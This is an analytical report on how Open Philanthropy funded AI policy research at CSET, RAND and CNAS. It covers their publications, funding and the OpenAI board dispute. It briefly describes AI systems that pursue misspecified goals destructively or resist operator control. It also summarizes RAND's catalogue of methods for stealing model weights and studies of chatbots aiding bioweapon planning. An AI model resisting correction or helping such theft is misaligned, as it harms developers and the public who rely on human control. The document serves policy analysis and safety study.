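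- **Failures of robustness** happen when a system meets unfamiliar or faulty inputs. In one scenario, an American missile defense system mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for missile launches and fires interceptors, and Chinese commanders, thinking they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike.
- **Failures of specification** happen when a system pursues a goal that differs subtly from the one its operators had in mind. Managers at a chip factory tell their software to minimize unplanned stoppages on the packaging line. It destroys the machines that make the chips, which leaves nothing to package.
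- **Failures of assurance** happen when people cannot properly monitor or control a system. Dispatchers notice that software is sending ambulances to a few overloaded hospitals, but they do nothing because its odd decisions have always worked out before.

Arnold and Toner listed competitive pressure first among the conditions that make accidents more likely, citing the 737 MAX, which Boeing developed in a hurry to match an Airbus. Their brief therefore also describes a structural risk. They recommended a federal system for reporting accidents and near misses, more money for safety research, and a national testbed where developers could stress-test their systems. They also recommended international cooperation, possibly including China, which "faces the same accident risks as other AI powers".

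The paper gives one sentence to the danger that had most worried Karnofsky, that an AI system might "actively resist being controlled", either by design or as a strategy it had learned in training. The example is an airliner whose stabilization software dampens the pilots' attempts to correct its course, which is much closer to the 737 MAX than to a machine that schemes against its operators.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of five short papers, explained AI safety research to non-engineers and reported no new findings. The first three, an overview and papers on robustness and interpretability, came out by the summer of 2021. A paper on specification followed, and one in 2024 covered how a system can report its own uncertainty reliably. For another brief, CSET used its own map of the scientific literature to trace research on three areas of AI safety, including robustness. Toner also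 ran a technical grant program, which CSET described as multimillion-dollar in *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). CSET money supported a Stanford study of how well measures of reliability predict a system's performance in real use.

Toner co-wrote *AI Accidents* with Arnold, and her profile lists the *Key Concepts* series among her work. She came to CSET from Open Philanthropy, so her interest in accidents is better evidence that the funder backed people who already shared its concerns than that its funding changed their views. Other CSET researchers later took up the subject, proposing a scheme for reporting AI incidents in March 2024. A CSET follow-up set out what developers should have to record under a mandatory version. This work developed the first recommendation in *AI Accidents*.

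### AI that does AI research

In the summer of 2025 CSET held a closed workshop on whether AI could take over AI development, and in January 2026 it published the results as *When AI Builds AI*. Its evidence was the judgment of experts who disagreed strongly. The report described where they unexpectedly agreed, where they really differed, and what further data would help. In its annual report, CSET calls the topic central among AI insiders but "largely absent from policy conversations".

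This work is closer than any other described here to what Open Philanthropy had in mind when it began funding AI, since each generation of systems could speed up the next. It came seven years after the launch grant. Toner's remarks in an interview with CSET when she took over as director may explain the delay. She said that researchers once had to choose between concrete questions about fairly basic systems and abstract speculation about advanced ones, but that by 2025 they could often do concrete work on systems that were already quite advanced.

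### How the reports sort

Most of these reports mention more than one danger, so the table below sorts them by what their main recommendation would accomplish, under accident, misuse, structural risk or competition. For example, a report is listed under accident if its main recommendation would keep systems from malfunctioning, and under competition if it would keep the United States ahead of a rival.

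| Publication | Evidence | Main description | Also touches on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Keeping Top AI Talent* (2019) | Where AI graduates settled | Competition | |
| *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021) | Tests of GPT-3 | Misuse | Competition |
| *AI Accidents* (2021) | Invented scenarios | Accident | Structural |
| *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021–2024) | Technical research | Accident | |
| *Decoding Intentions* (2023) | Scholarship and case studies | Structural | Accident |
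| *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) | Nearly 3,000 contract awards | Competition | |
| *When AI Builds AI* (2026) | Expert workshop | Unclear | Accident, structural |

*When AI Builds AI* is hard to place because its main advice is to gather more data, which would serve any of the four. The talent report could count as structural work if one believes a secure American lead would give developers time to be careful, but CSET does not make that argument in its summaries. Some reports fit nowhere in the table, such as *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (May 2025), in which Jack Corrigan argued that the largest technology companies could use their control of data, computing power and distribution to stifle rivals, and proposed a more open market as the remedy.

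The best datasets in the table come from reports on competition. Arms races were one of Open Philanthropy's two main reasons for the grant, but only one report, *Decoding Intentions*, is mainly about them, and it relies on existing scholarship.

### Why rivals and talent suited the readers

Intelligence agencies already use estimates of what rival states can do, and a study of PLA contracts gives them more evidence that they can check against their own sources. Research on foreign talent is similarly useful to Congress, which writes the immigration laws, to the federal departments that carry them out, and to defense companies when they cannot hire. Someone can cite a figure such as 90 percent retention in a hearing and then propose a specific change to the rules.

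Accident risk gave defense readers much less to work with than disinformation did in 2021. Large machine learning accidents were so rare that Arnold and Toner had to make up their examples. Most of their recommendations were for Congress, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and civilian regulators, and none gave the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies a specific task. Disinformation had a known adversary in Russia, which may be why defense readers took it up so readily, but accidents have none. In the missile defense scenario, officers would have to distrust a system their own side built, at a time when, as the brief noted, their competitors may be moving quickly. Officials' questions still help set the research agenda, according to CSET's *Funding Policy*, so their preferences also affect what the center publishes.

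Accident risk reached military readers when CSET presented it as a problem of using a tool well, which gave officers who wanted the tool a reason to read about its risks. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, published by CSET in April 2025, Emelia Probasco, Toner and two colleagues described how AI could help commanders understand a battle and decide faster. They then warned about biased data and overreliance on automation, and called for a clearly limited scope, solid training and constant attention to risk.

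Someone who read only CSET's talent and procurement studies would conclude that the United States should stay ahead, without learning why CSET's main funder, Open Philanthropy, thought a lead was not enough. In 2025 CSET named its first spring symposium "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". In the priorities from its latest strategic review, the American and Chinese technology sectors come first and the security and governance of the most advanced AI come last, though CSET says it is expanding that work. One would expect the opposite order if Open Philanthropy had been dictating the agenda, so CSET's readers seem to have influenced its choice of subjects more than its funder did.

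### "Decoding Intentions" and the OpenAI board

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner published *Decoding Intentions*. They asked how a government or company can make a promise about AI that others will believe. Their answer drew on the theory of costly signals, which holds that a promise is credible when the person making it will pay a price for breaking it. CSET describes four kinds of cost in the executive summary:

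- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon, such as a promise to test models.
- **Sunk costs** are paid at the start, for example by building expensive facilities for testing.
- **Installment costs** fall due later and keep coming, as when a country accepts continuing checks on the chips in its data centers.
- **Reducible costs** are paid up front but may be recovered, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

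The report's case studies covered military AI, governments' promises about democratic uses of AI, and the release of language models by private companies. It recommended that leaders plan their signals as part of a larger strategy and practice them in exercises and in talks with allies and competitors. It warned that rivals might misread even sincere signals, which could lead to escalation. Open Philanthropy had based its grant on the same concern about an arms race, which the report expressed in the vocabulary of international relations.

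The dispute was over a few pages in the company case study. The researchers counted the long document in which OpenAI disclosed the risks of GPT-4 as a costly signal, but they thought the earlier release of ChatGPT had overshadowed it and pushed competitors to hurry. Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product, and so had avoided adding to the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have caused. They classified the delay as an installment cost.

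Toner had sat on OpenAI's board since 2021. That November, the *New York Times* reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained to her about the paper. In an email to colleagues, he called it dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, and wrote that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended it as an academic analysis of how the public can judge the intentions of AI developers. According to the *Times*, senior people at OpenAI then discussed whether to remove her.

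On November 17 the board instead fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. After nearly all the staff threatened to leave, he returned within days and Toner left the board. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that the directors had already been seriously discussing firing Altman, and that he had lied to other board members in an attempt to push her out over the paper, which further damaged their trust in him. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, responded that an outside review had found that the decision was not based on concerns about product safety.

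The episode is fairly good evidence that CSET was independent of OpenAI. Toner's seat on OpenAI's board gave her a reason to avoid criticizing the company, and CSET had recently worked with it on disinformation, but the paper still compared it unfavorably with a competitor. OpenAI also had little financial influence over CSET. It is not on CSET's list of donors, although the list includes the safety fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped found.

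The paper's independence from Open Philanthropy is harder to judge, because the paper praised Anthropic, a company in which the funder had a financial interest. The funder had also granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. There is no sign that anyone at Open Philanthropy asked for the comparison, and the argument follows from a worry about racing that Toner had held for years. Still, a critic of Anthropic could reasonably point out that both Toner and her funder were well disposed toward the company.

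Altman's objection also had some merit as a matter of governance, because a director who publicly rates her own company below a competitor puts the company in an awkward position, even if she is right. CSET's current rules require employees to disclose outside relationships that overlap with their work, and allow for extra disclosure in a report or withdrawal from a project. Under those rules, a researcher in Toner's position would have a strong reason to leave that section to her co-authors.

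### Leadership and money in 2026

Toner has run CSET since September 2, 2025, when she succeeded Dewey Murdick as interim executive director. She still had the interim title when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, but her profile no longer includes the word "interim". Cara LaPointe, who previously led strategic assessment for the Department of the Navy, became director of analysis, according to HSToday's *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role*. In October 2025 CSET set up a six-member advisory board that included Alan Estevez, who had overseen export controls as under secretary of commerce. Toner has said that CSET has no "house view" and that its researchers may disagree even on contentious questions.

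As a former Open Philanthropy analyst was taking charge of CSET, the center's latest list of donors no longer included the funder. The enhanced agreement that CSET announced in 2021 ran to 2025, and the annual report lists no 2025 gift from either Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving. Craig Falls, an individual donor, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, each gave $1 million or more. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, gave between $100,000 and $999,999, as did the NobleReach, Smith Richardson and Hewlett foundations. Hewlett had awarded $275,000 for twelve months in October 2024, according to Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*. Smaller gifts came from Apple, Nvidia, two defense contractors and Richard Danzig, whose report for CNAS had supplied part of the argument for founding CSET.

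The lower ends of the published ranges add up to about $2.4 million. The total could be much higher, because the top range has no upper limit, but Open Philanthropy's grants had averaged about $15 million a year. This does not prove that the funder has stopped supporting CSET, which may count only new gifts and not payments on older grants. Some earlier money may also remain unspent, and a grant made in 2026 would not appear. CSET's funding page, which groups donors by size without dates, still lists Open Philanthropy under its old name as the only donor above $10 million. Neither that page nor the annual report explains what happened when the agreement ended.

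If the funder has withdrawn, CSET will depend more on technology companies and their founders, who have a more direct stake in AI policy than Moskovitz and Tuna did in 2019. In 2025, the year of Google.org's gift, CSET published Corrigan's report on the power of the largest technology companies, which is some evidence that such donors do not control what it publishes.

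## RAND's gifts and its AI security center

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, became president of RAND in July 2022, soon after he left the White House. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion. The gift was small relative to RAND's income, which was about $470 million in fiscal 2025, according to its *How We're Funded*. But most of that income is tied to research questions set by clients.

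### How RAND normally gets its questions

RAND's biggest clients are federal agencies, and it does much of its work for them through its four federally funded research centers. Three serve the Pentagon. Project AIR FORCE dates from RAND's founding, the Arroyo Center has worked for the Army since 1982, and the National Defense Research Institute works for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the Navy and the Marine Corps. The Department of Homeland Security sponsors the fourth. RAND lists recruiting, weapons purchasing and threat assessment among the centers' subjects.

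These centers exist only to produce studies that help their clients, and the government keeps reviewing them and opening them to competition. The arrangement gives RAND access to officials and steady work, some of it on classified subjects, but leaves little room to spend the Army's money on questions the Army has not asked.

Foundations also often fund specific projects. The John A. Hartford Foundation gave RAND $175,000 to develop measures for an assessment, and RAND runs a five-year gun violence research program for Arnold Ventures, according to *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners*. The same article reports that the Carnegie Corporation gave RAND $4.9 million from 2014 to 2019, mostly for work on peace and security.

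Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, once bought a RAND study in this ordinary way. In May 2014 Vermont's governor signed a law that required the state to report on the consequences of legalizing marijuana. The state could find only $20,000, and Beau Kilmer, who co-directed RAND's drug policy center, thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000. Good Ventures paid the $103,000 difference. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* sets out the question, the deadline of January 2015, the budget and several reservations, including that RAND's rates seemed "fairly high" and that Vermont would have produced some sort of report anyway. Anyone can use that page to compare the finished study with what Good Ventures paid for.

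### Gifts at the president's discretion

A discretionary gift comes without a question, a deadline or a promised report. Open Philanthropy provides the money, Matheny decides how to use it, and Open Philanthropy's website then describes what he chose. He put the first $5.5 million into a technology policy training program and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. Open Philanthropy gave a short explanation: it had been impressed by his work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House, and it thought RAND could use the money to great effect. (The page calls CSET the "Center for Security and Technology", an odd slip from a funder that had given the center more than $100 million.)

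Between April 2023 and September 2025 Open Philanthropy made seven awards to RAND for AI and emerging technology.

| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training program; research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training program; research fund; RAND's graduate school; a new center for China studies |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training program; research fund |
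| July 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a project that tests AI models |
| **Total** | **$42 million** | |

All but the Canary award were gifts for Matheny to allocate. These gifts totaled $32 million over 25 months, and the first was larger than everything Carnegie gave RAND in six years.

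Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant, recommended the gifts of April and October 2023, April 2024 and May 2025. Trevor Levin, of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, recommended the gift of August 2024, according to Open Philanthropy. The funder has published little reasoning for any of the gifts. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* covers the $10.5 million gift in a short paragraph and a list of four uses, with no budget, schedule or reservations. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* gives the purpose of the $6 million gift only as "To support the work of the RAND Corporation."

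Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, the entry for the latest discretionary gift, appears to be copied from the October 2023 page. It lists the same uses in the same words, still calling the China center "new" 19 months later. It also describes the gift as following the July 2024 support, omitting the $6 million given in August 2024. The entry therefore gives little information about how RAND used the 2025 money.

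Some of the uses are only distantly related to AI risk. The graduate school, now called the RAND School of Public Policy, trains policy analysts, and a center for China studies could as easily feed the preoccupation with rivalry that Open Philanthropy had criticized in 2019. Open Philanthropy still counted these gifts as work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". This suggests that Matheny had real discretion. It also means the $42 million probably overstates what RAND spent on AI.

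Giving Matheny discretion over the money limited Open Philanthropy's control. Open Philanthropy did not have to approve a study's question, and he could presumably drop a disappointing project without asking anyone. A project grant like the one for Vermont gives a donor far more say over the subject. But Open Philanthropy knew whom it was trusting, having written in 2019 that Matheny broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible. It also paid in six installments over about two years, so he could hope for another and had a reason to keep the donor's priorities in mind, even if nobody mentioned them. There is no public sign that this changed any of his decisions, but so little was put in writing that there might be none even if it had.

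By May 2024, Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program had made a separate $14 million gift, also to be spent at Matheny's discretion. Matheny assigned it to policy and technical research on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and to training people for the field. According to Open Philanthropy, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led the program, recommended the gift. It brought the total to $56 million.

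Jaan Tallinn supported the same center at RAND on a much smaller scale. His Survival and Flourishing Fund asks a panel of evaluators how much good extra money would do at each applicant, and Tallinn then decides how far to defer to each evaluator. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation of $1,022,000 for general support of the Technology and Security Policy Center. The fund had already advanced $490,000 of it, and $22,000 depended on RAND finding matching donations. The announcement shows how much each panel of evaluators recommended, which is more than Open Philanthropy's pages disclose, although three of the twelve evaluators remain anonymous.

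The Canary award is Open Philanthropy's most recent known award. RAND updated its donor list in October 2026, but the list still covers fiscal 2025, so it would not show a gift from 2026.

### From two centers to RAND CAST

The first two centers in RAND's division for global and emerging risks were the Technology and Security Policy Center and the Meselson Center. The Meselson Center worked on biological threats and emerging technologies. RAND built its Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) on these two. The name changed in 2025 or later, since Tallinn's 2025 recommendation still used the old one.

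RAND states that much of CAST's research is "independently initiated and supported by donors". CAST staff can choose a question and then seek donors to fund it, which is close to the reverse of RAND's normal practice, where a client such as the Army sets the question. A center like this could hardly have grown on commissioned work alone, because in 2023 few agencies had a budget line for subjects such as the theft of AI models. The clearest effect of the gifts is probably that RAND now employs a large group of people to study such questions.

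CAST has eight areas of research:

- biology and AI;
- the security of AI systems;
- computing power, including how governments can use it as a tool of policy;
- the energy that AI needs;
- law and governance;
- society's resilience to pandemics and biological attacks;
- "mirror life", a hypothetical organism built from mirror-image molecules that might endanger all humans, animals and plants;
- "AI analysts", software that would do some of CAST's own research.

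Several of these concern people who might use technology to do harm, or a government's ability to stop them. None is about AI systems that malfunction or pursue the wrong goal, the danger that most worried Karnofsky in 2016. CAST deals with that danger mainly through Canary, where a partner does most of the work on it.

### Canary

Canary is a joint project of RAND and METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help. Their evaluations give a model tasks that resemble parts of a dangerous activity and measure how well it does them. They want it to be possible by 2027 to test any new AI system rigorously before its release, according to The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024). They also plan to share methods and findings with policymakers and other researchers.

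The Audacious Project, a funding collaborative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for Canary in 2024, and about $17 million of that supports METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Most of the remaining $21 million or so presumably went to RAND. The collaborative's members include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, none known for a special interest in AI catastrophe, so Canary gave RAND funding for AI work from well outside effective altruism.

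In the partnership, METR tests whether models can act as autonomous agents, while RAND's evaluations deal mainly with misuse, such as help with biological attacks. This division suits both organizations, because METR's founders set it up to do autonomy testing and RAND has spent 75 years studying adversaries. The Audacious Project described misuse in cyber or biological attacks as a well-known risk and AI autonomy as one of the "less obvious" ones, so RAND's work is also easier to explain in Washington.

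Open Philanthropy's $10 million was in addition to the Audacious money. RAND's *Canary* names the Audacious Project as the main supporter and attributes other support to "RAND's discretionary research funds" and partners, without mentioning Open Philanthropy. Those discretionary funds may well include Open Philanthropy's earlier gifts, but the page does not give enough detail to tell.

Canary also depends on AI companies for access to their models. Matheny called it RAND's first project to assess the most advanced systems "while still in development", and only the developer can give outside testers access to an unreleased model. RAND and METR had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic by 2024. A tester who publishes harsh results might find it harder to get access to the next model. Philanthropic money does not remove that pressure, although it means RAND does not also have to ask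 the companies to pay.

### The theft of AI models

In May 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND 2024), by Sella Nevo with four co-authors from RAND and one from the company Pattern Labs. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they hold nearly all of its abilities. Nevo and colleagues focused on weights because a thief who has them avoids the cost of training. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while they estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief could also bypass any restrictions or monitoring by the developer.

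RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 worked at leading AI companies and six were government security specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting outdated software, bribing staff, planting a job candidate and sending soldiers into the building. Most of the methods have been used against real targets, and some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

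The experts scored each method's feasibility from 1 to 5 for five categories of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with ordinary defenses. Nevo and colleagues settled on rough consensus scores after several rounds of comments and some workshops. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for amateurs and criminals but feasible for governments, so a company that plans only for ordinary hackers would miss them.

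The five security levels match the five categories of attacker. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who strike at random | Multifactor login; commercial security software |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers; outside security reviews |
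| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorists, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Software that hinders copying; two independent layers of defense |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies in routine operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| 5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

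Nevo and colleagues wrote that no company could reach level 5 in 2024, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The difficulty is partly commercial, because companies sell access to their models over the internet, which is hard to combine with an isolated network. Even level 4 makes work slower and less convenient.

The experts agreed on the basic protections but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought that level 3 would keep everyone out, while others thought that nothing would seriously slow a major state's best hackers. Some also insisted that a company cannot protect its weights unless it limits access to a few dozen people or fewer, which others found unnecessary or unworkable. Nevo and colleagues offered the levels as rough guidance, not as a standard.

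The report covers only theft. It leaves out people who misuse a model through its normal interface, and models whose developers publish the weights, since there is no point in guarding a file that anyone can download. Its advice therefore matters most if developers keep their strongest models private, which is a disputed choice. Nevo and colleagues wrote that a developer should weigh whether the risks of a future model justify controlling access to it, but they did not argue for keeping models private in general.

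Theft of AI models was an easy subject to bring to RAND's readers because it involves a culprit, and people in security routinely rank culprits, from hobbyists to foreign intelligence services. Protection against theft, like a limit on chip exports, also appeals both to officials who want to stay ahead of China and to researchers who want fewer people to be able to run a dangerous model.

Karnofsky's worry about a system that resists its makers does not appear among the 38 methods, all of which start with a human attacker. Others have since added it, including the SL5 Task Force, which is named after RAND's highest security level and is trying both to make that level achievable and to prevent "loss of control." The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that started the task force, reports in its *Annual Report 2025* that AI companies, chip makers, data center operators and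 national security leaders are taking part. This is fairly good evidence that RAND's security scale was useful to practitioners, regardless of who funded it.

The report attributes its funding to "gifts from RAND supporters" but names none of them, although RAND commits in the standard text at the front to disclosing how it funds its published research. The Meselson Center did the work, so the money could have come from the AI gifts, the biosecurity gift or another donor.

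Matheny co-wrote an interim version in 2023. The acknowledgments in the final report list 11 people who helped with "editing, reviewing, and strategic thinking", including Matheny and Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy into AI. One of the two formal peer reviewers worked at CNAS, another Open Philanthropy grantee. Ten years earlier, when Good Ventures paid for the Vermont study, RAND staff had reviewed the funder's web page before publication.

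This has limited significance, because Karnofsky knew the subject, the report lists the help, and most of its recommendations are ordinary good practice that security specialists with no link to the funder also supported. RAND's general position, stated in *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation*, is that its findings "do not necessarily reflect the policy preferences" of donors. But readers would need the donors' names to judge whether that is true of this report.

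### Chatbots and biological weapons

In other early RAND work on AI misuse, Christopher Mouton and colleagues studied whether a chatbot would help people plan a large biological attack. They published an interim report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, in October 2023. The chatbots had not given explicit instructions for making a weapon, but some of their answers could have helped with planning an attack.

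The interim report had no comparison group, a serious weakness because a search engine might have helped just as much. The final study, published in January 2024, added one. Mouton and colleagues had about a dozen small teams play the attackers and gave them a few weeks to write a plan. Some teams could use only the internet, and others also had a chatbot. Experts scored how likely each plan was to work. The plans written with a chatbot did not score significantly better or worse than the others, and the chatbots' information mostly matched what was already available online.

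The study had so few teams that it could have missed a modest benefit. It tested planning, not laboratory work, and used models from 2023. Mouton and colleagues did not claim that later models would be equally harmless. Still, the study did not provide proof that chatbots were already helping would-be bioterrorists.

That counts against the idea that the gifts bought RAND's conclusions. By October 2023 Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million for technology work, and it also had its own biosecurity program. A finding that chatbots gave attackers real help would have strengthened the case for both the gifts and the program. RAND instead published a null result three months after the $10.5 million gift, and Open Philanthropy gave it another $13.5 million in three gifts later that year. RAND had also disappointed the Gates Foundation in 2018, when it found that a teaching program the foundation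 backed had failed to improve graduation rates.

The result is weaker evidence about the choice of subject, because even a reassuring study draws officials' attention to engineered pathogens. Open Philanthropy also may not have disliked the answer, since a funder that pays for advice to improve decisions should be glad to learn that a danger is smaller than it feared.

In 2025 Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey challenged this finding in another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that models released in 2024 could already guide a user through technical steps that earlier assessments had assumed only hands-on experience could teach. The same year, researchers including staff of the nonprofit SecureBio released the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI's model o3 answered about 44 percent correctly,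 while expert virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialties. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with little training make biological weapons.

RAND thus became more worried as the models improved, and people elsewhere reached similar conclusions, as one would expect if the evidence drove the change. But not all of them were independent of RAND's donors. For example, the funding round that recommended about $1 million for RAND's center also recommended $754,000 for SecureBio.

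Later evidence is more mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to the steps of producing a virus, some with chatbots and some with only the internet. Very few people in either group finished the whole sequence, and the difference between the groups was not significant, although those with chatbots did somewhat better on most individual steps. Answering virology questions is evidently easier for a model than guiding an untrained person through lab work. The 2024 study tested neither ability, since its teams only had to write a plan.

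## Small grants to the Center for a New American Security

Open Philanthropy mostly paid for particular projects at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), whereas it created CSET and gave RAND's president money to allocate as he liked. The funder's website lists seven grants to CNAS totaling $6.3 million, about 6 percent of what CSET received. CNAS, a defense think tank that Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell founded in 2007, already had dozens of other donors. By February 2021 at least 16 people formerly affiliated with it had joined the Biden administration, according to Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021).

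### "Technology Roulette"

The first grant, of $260,000 in August 2017, supported Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary. Danzig had already drafted a manuscript on the risks of advanced technology. According to Open Philanthropy, the money would let him revise and publish it, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Open Philanthropy said it broadly agreed with his concerns and thought his background made him well suited to spreading them. Helen Toner, who later helped found CSET, investigated the grant for the funder.

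CNAS published the result, *Technology Roulette*, in May 2018. Danzig accepted that the US military had strong reasons to seek technological superiority over its adversaries, but he argued that superiority is not the same as security.

1. New military technologies are complex, opaque and interactive. Experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks suggests that they will produce accidents, unexpected effects and openings for sabotage.
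2. The usual defense of superiority is that it deters enemies. But deterrence, Danzig wrote, is "a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents".
3. Rivals usually copy an innovation soon after it appears, and many of them will have lower safety standards and less money to spend on safety.
4. Each American advance therefore tends to increase the number of dangerous systems in the world and the ways they can interact. The risk of losing control rises as the United States succeeds.

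Danzig's idea of losing control was broader than Karnofsky's case of an AI system that resists correction. It included a virus escaping from a laboratory and two automated systems provoking each other. He thought the standard remedy of keeping "humans in the loop" had a small and shrinking benefit.

Danzig recommended that the Pentagon move some of its effort from planning for attacks to planning for accidents. He wanted engineers to design for failure and recovery from the start, because the insecurity of computer networks shows how expensive it is to add safety after people depend on a technology. His most demanding proposal was that the United States help its opponents control their own systems through agreed reporting, shared contingency plans, norms and treaties. Americans could suffer as much as anyone if another country accidentally released a pathogen or an AI system.

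Danzig thought nobody could reliably estimate these risks, which weakens his argument. A planner who accepts it in full still cannot tell how much superiority to give up for a given gain in safety, and Danzig did not ask the military to stop seeking superiority. In practice, the argument supports additional precautions more clearly than restraint.

Officials from IARPA, which Jason Matheny had been running, and from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, joined Danzig at the CNAS launch in June 2018, along with a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In September Open Philanthropy gave another $400,352 so that he could keep briefing American officials and also brief security leaders abroad, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security*. Danzig also presented his argument at the University of Oxford.

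This is one of the clearest cases in the record of a funder choosing an author because it agreed with him. Danzig had written his draft of *Technology Roulette* before the money arrived. When Open Philanthropy cited the paper in 2019 to justify creating CSET, it disclosed in a footnote that it had funded "outreach about the report", but not that it had also paid for Danzig to finish and publish it. The citation showed that a former Navy secretary shared the funder's view, which carried weight in Washington, but it was not independent support for that view.

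### The later grants

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Known or likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | $260,000 | Danzig's manuscript, workshop and speeches | *Technology Roulette* |
| September 2018 | $400,352 | More outreach by Danzig | Briefings in the United States and abroad |
| October 2020 | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security | Possibly an article on arms races |
| Not stated | $24,350 | Planning for AI governance projects | Possibly the 2022 grant |
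| September 2021 | $101,187 over 18 months | Working group on military AI | Unofficial talks with Chinese, Russian and European experts |
| July 2022 | $5,149,398 over three years | AI policy and governance | No specific product named |
| Not stated | $250,000 | Strategic lessons from COVID-19 | A report |
| **Total** | **$6,302,031** | | |

Scharre directed CNAS's technology program, and Luke Muehlhauser investigated the grant for Scharre's projects. Eight months after the grant, Scharre published *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), in which he argued that no AI arms race was under way. He still thought military competition was dangerous, because it could speed up warfare beyond human control and because countries that merely believed they were in a race might cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems. This is close to the structural risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described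 two years earlier. The article's timing and subject fit the grant, but they do not prove that the grant paid for it.

Open Philanthropy funded a working group of technical and policy experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to study confidence-building measures for military AI, which are steps that states take to avoid miscalculation and unintended conflict. A copy of the funder's database on Longterm Wiki (2026) dates the 18-month grant to September 2021. The Carnegie Corporation of New York also gave CNAS an 18-month grant that month to start unofficial talks among experts from nuclear-armed states, according to its *Center for a New American Security*. Carnegie asked for draft agreements on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches and on stopping incidents between autonomous systems from escalating. The two foundations were probably funding the same project.

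If so, Open Philanthropy's contribution was useful but replaceable. Carnegie had funded CNAS's work on AI and international security since 2018. It renewed its funding for the talks in June 2023, after Open Philanthropy's 18-month grant would have ended, and again in 2024.

### CNAS on safety and stability

CNAS had recommended confidence-building measures before the working group existed. Its January 2021 report described how states could use transparency, notification and monitoring to reduce the risk that military AI would start a war by accident (CNAS 2021). CNAS acknowledged that such measures were harder to arrange than in the Cold War because international competition had changed. Scharre said at a CNAS event that March that Carnegie had paid for the report. Toner, by then at CSET, spoke at the event.

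In December 2024, CNAS released a paper on testing military AI that came from almost two years of unofficial talks between American, Chinese and international groups of academics and former officials, with Russians in the international group (CNAS 2024). The participants tried to agree on model practices for testing and evaluating weapons that rely heavily on AI, to make them safer. Even if the paper grew out of the 2021 working group, most of the drafting came after Open Philanthropy's grant had ended.

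Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, had similar concerns and granted CNAS $100,000 in 2023 to study an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes an exercise at the resulting workshop in which American and Chinese drones crowd into the same area during a crisis. In March 2024 CNAS published a report on the same theme, which called for agreed rules for uncrewed vehicles. It noted that hostile states had accepted such rules for earlier weapons, as Washington and Moscow did for their navies in 1972.

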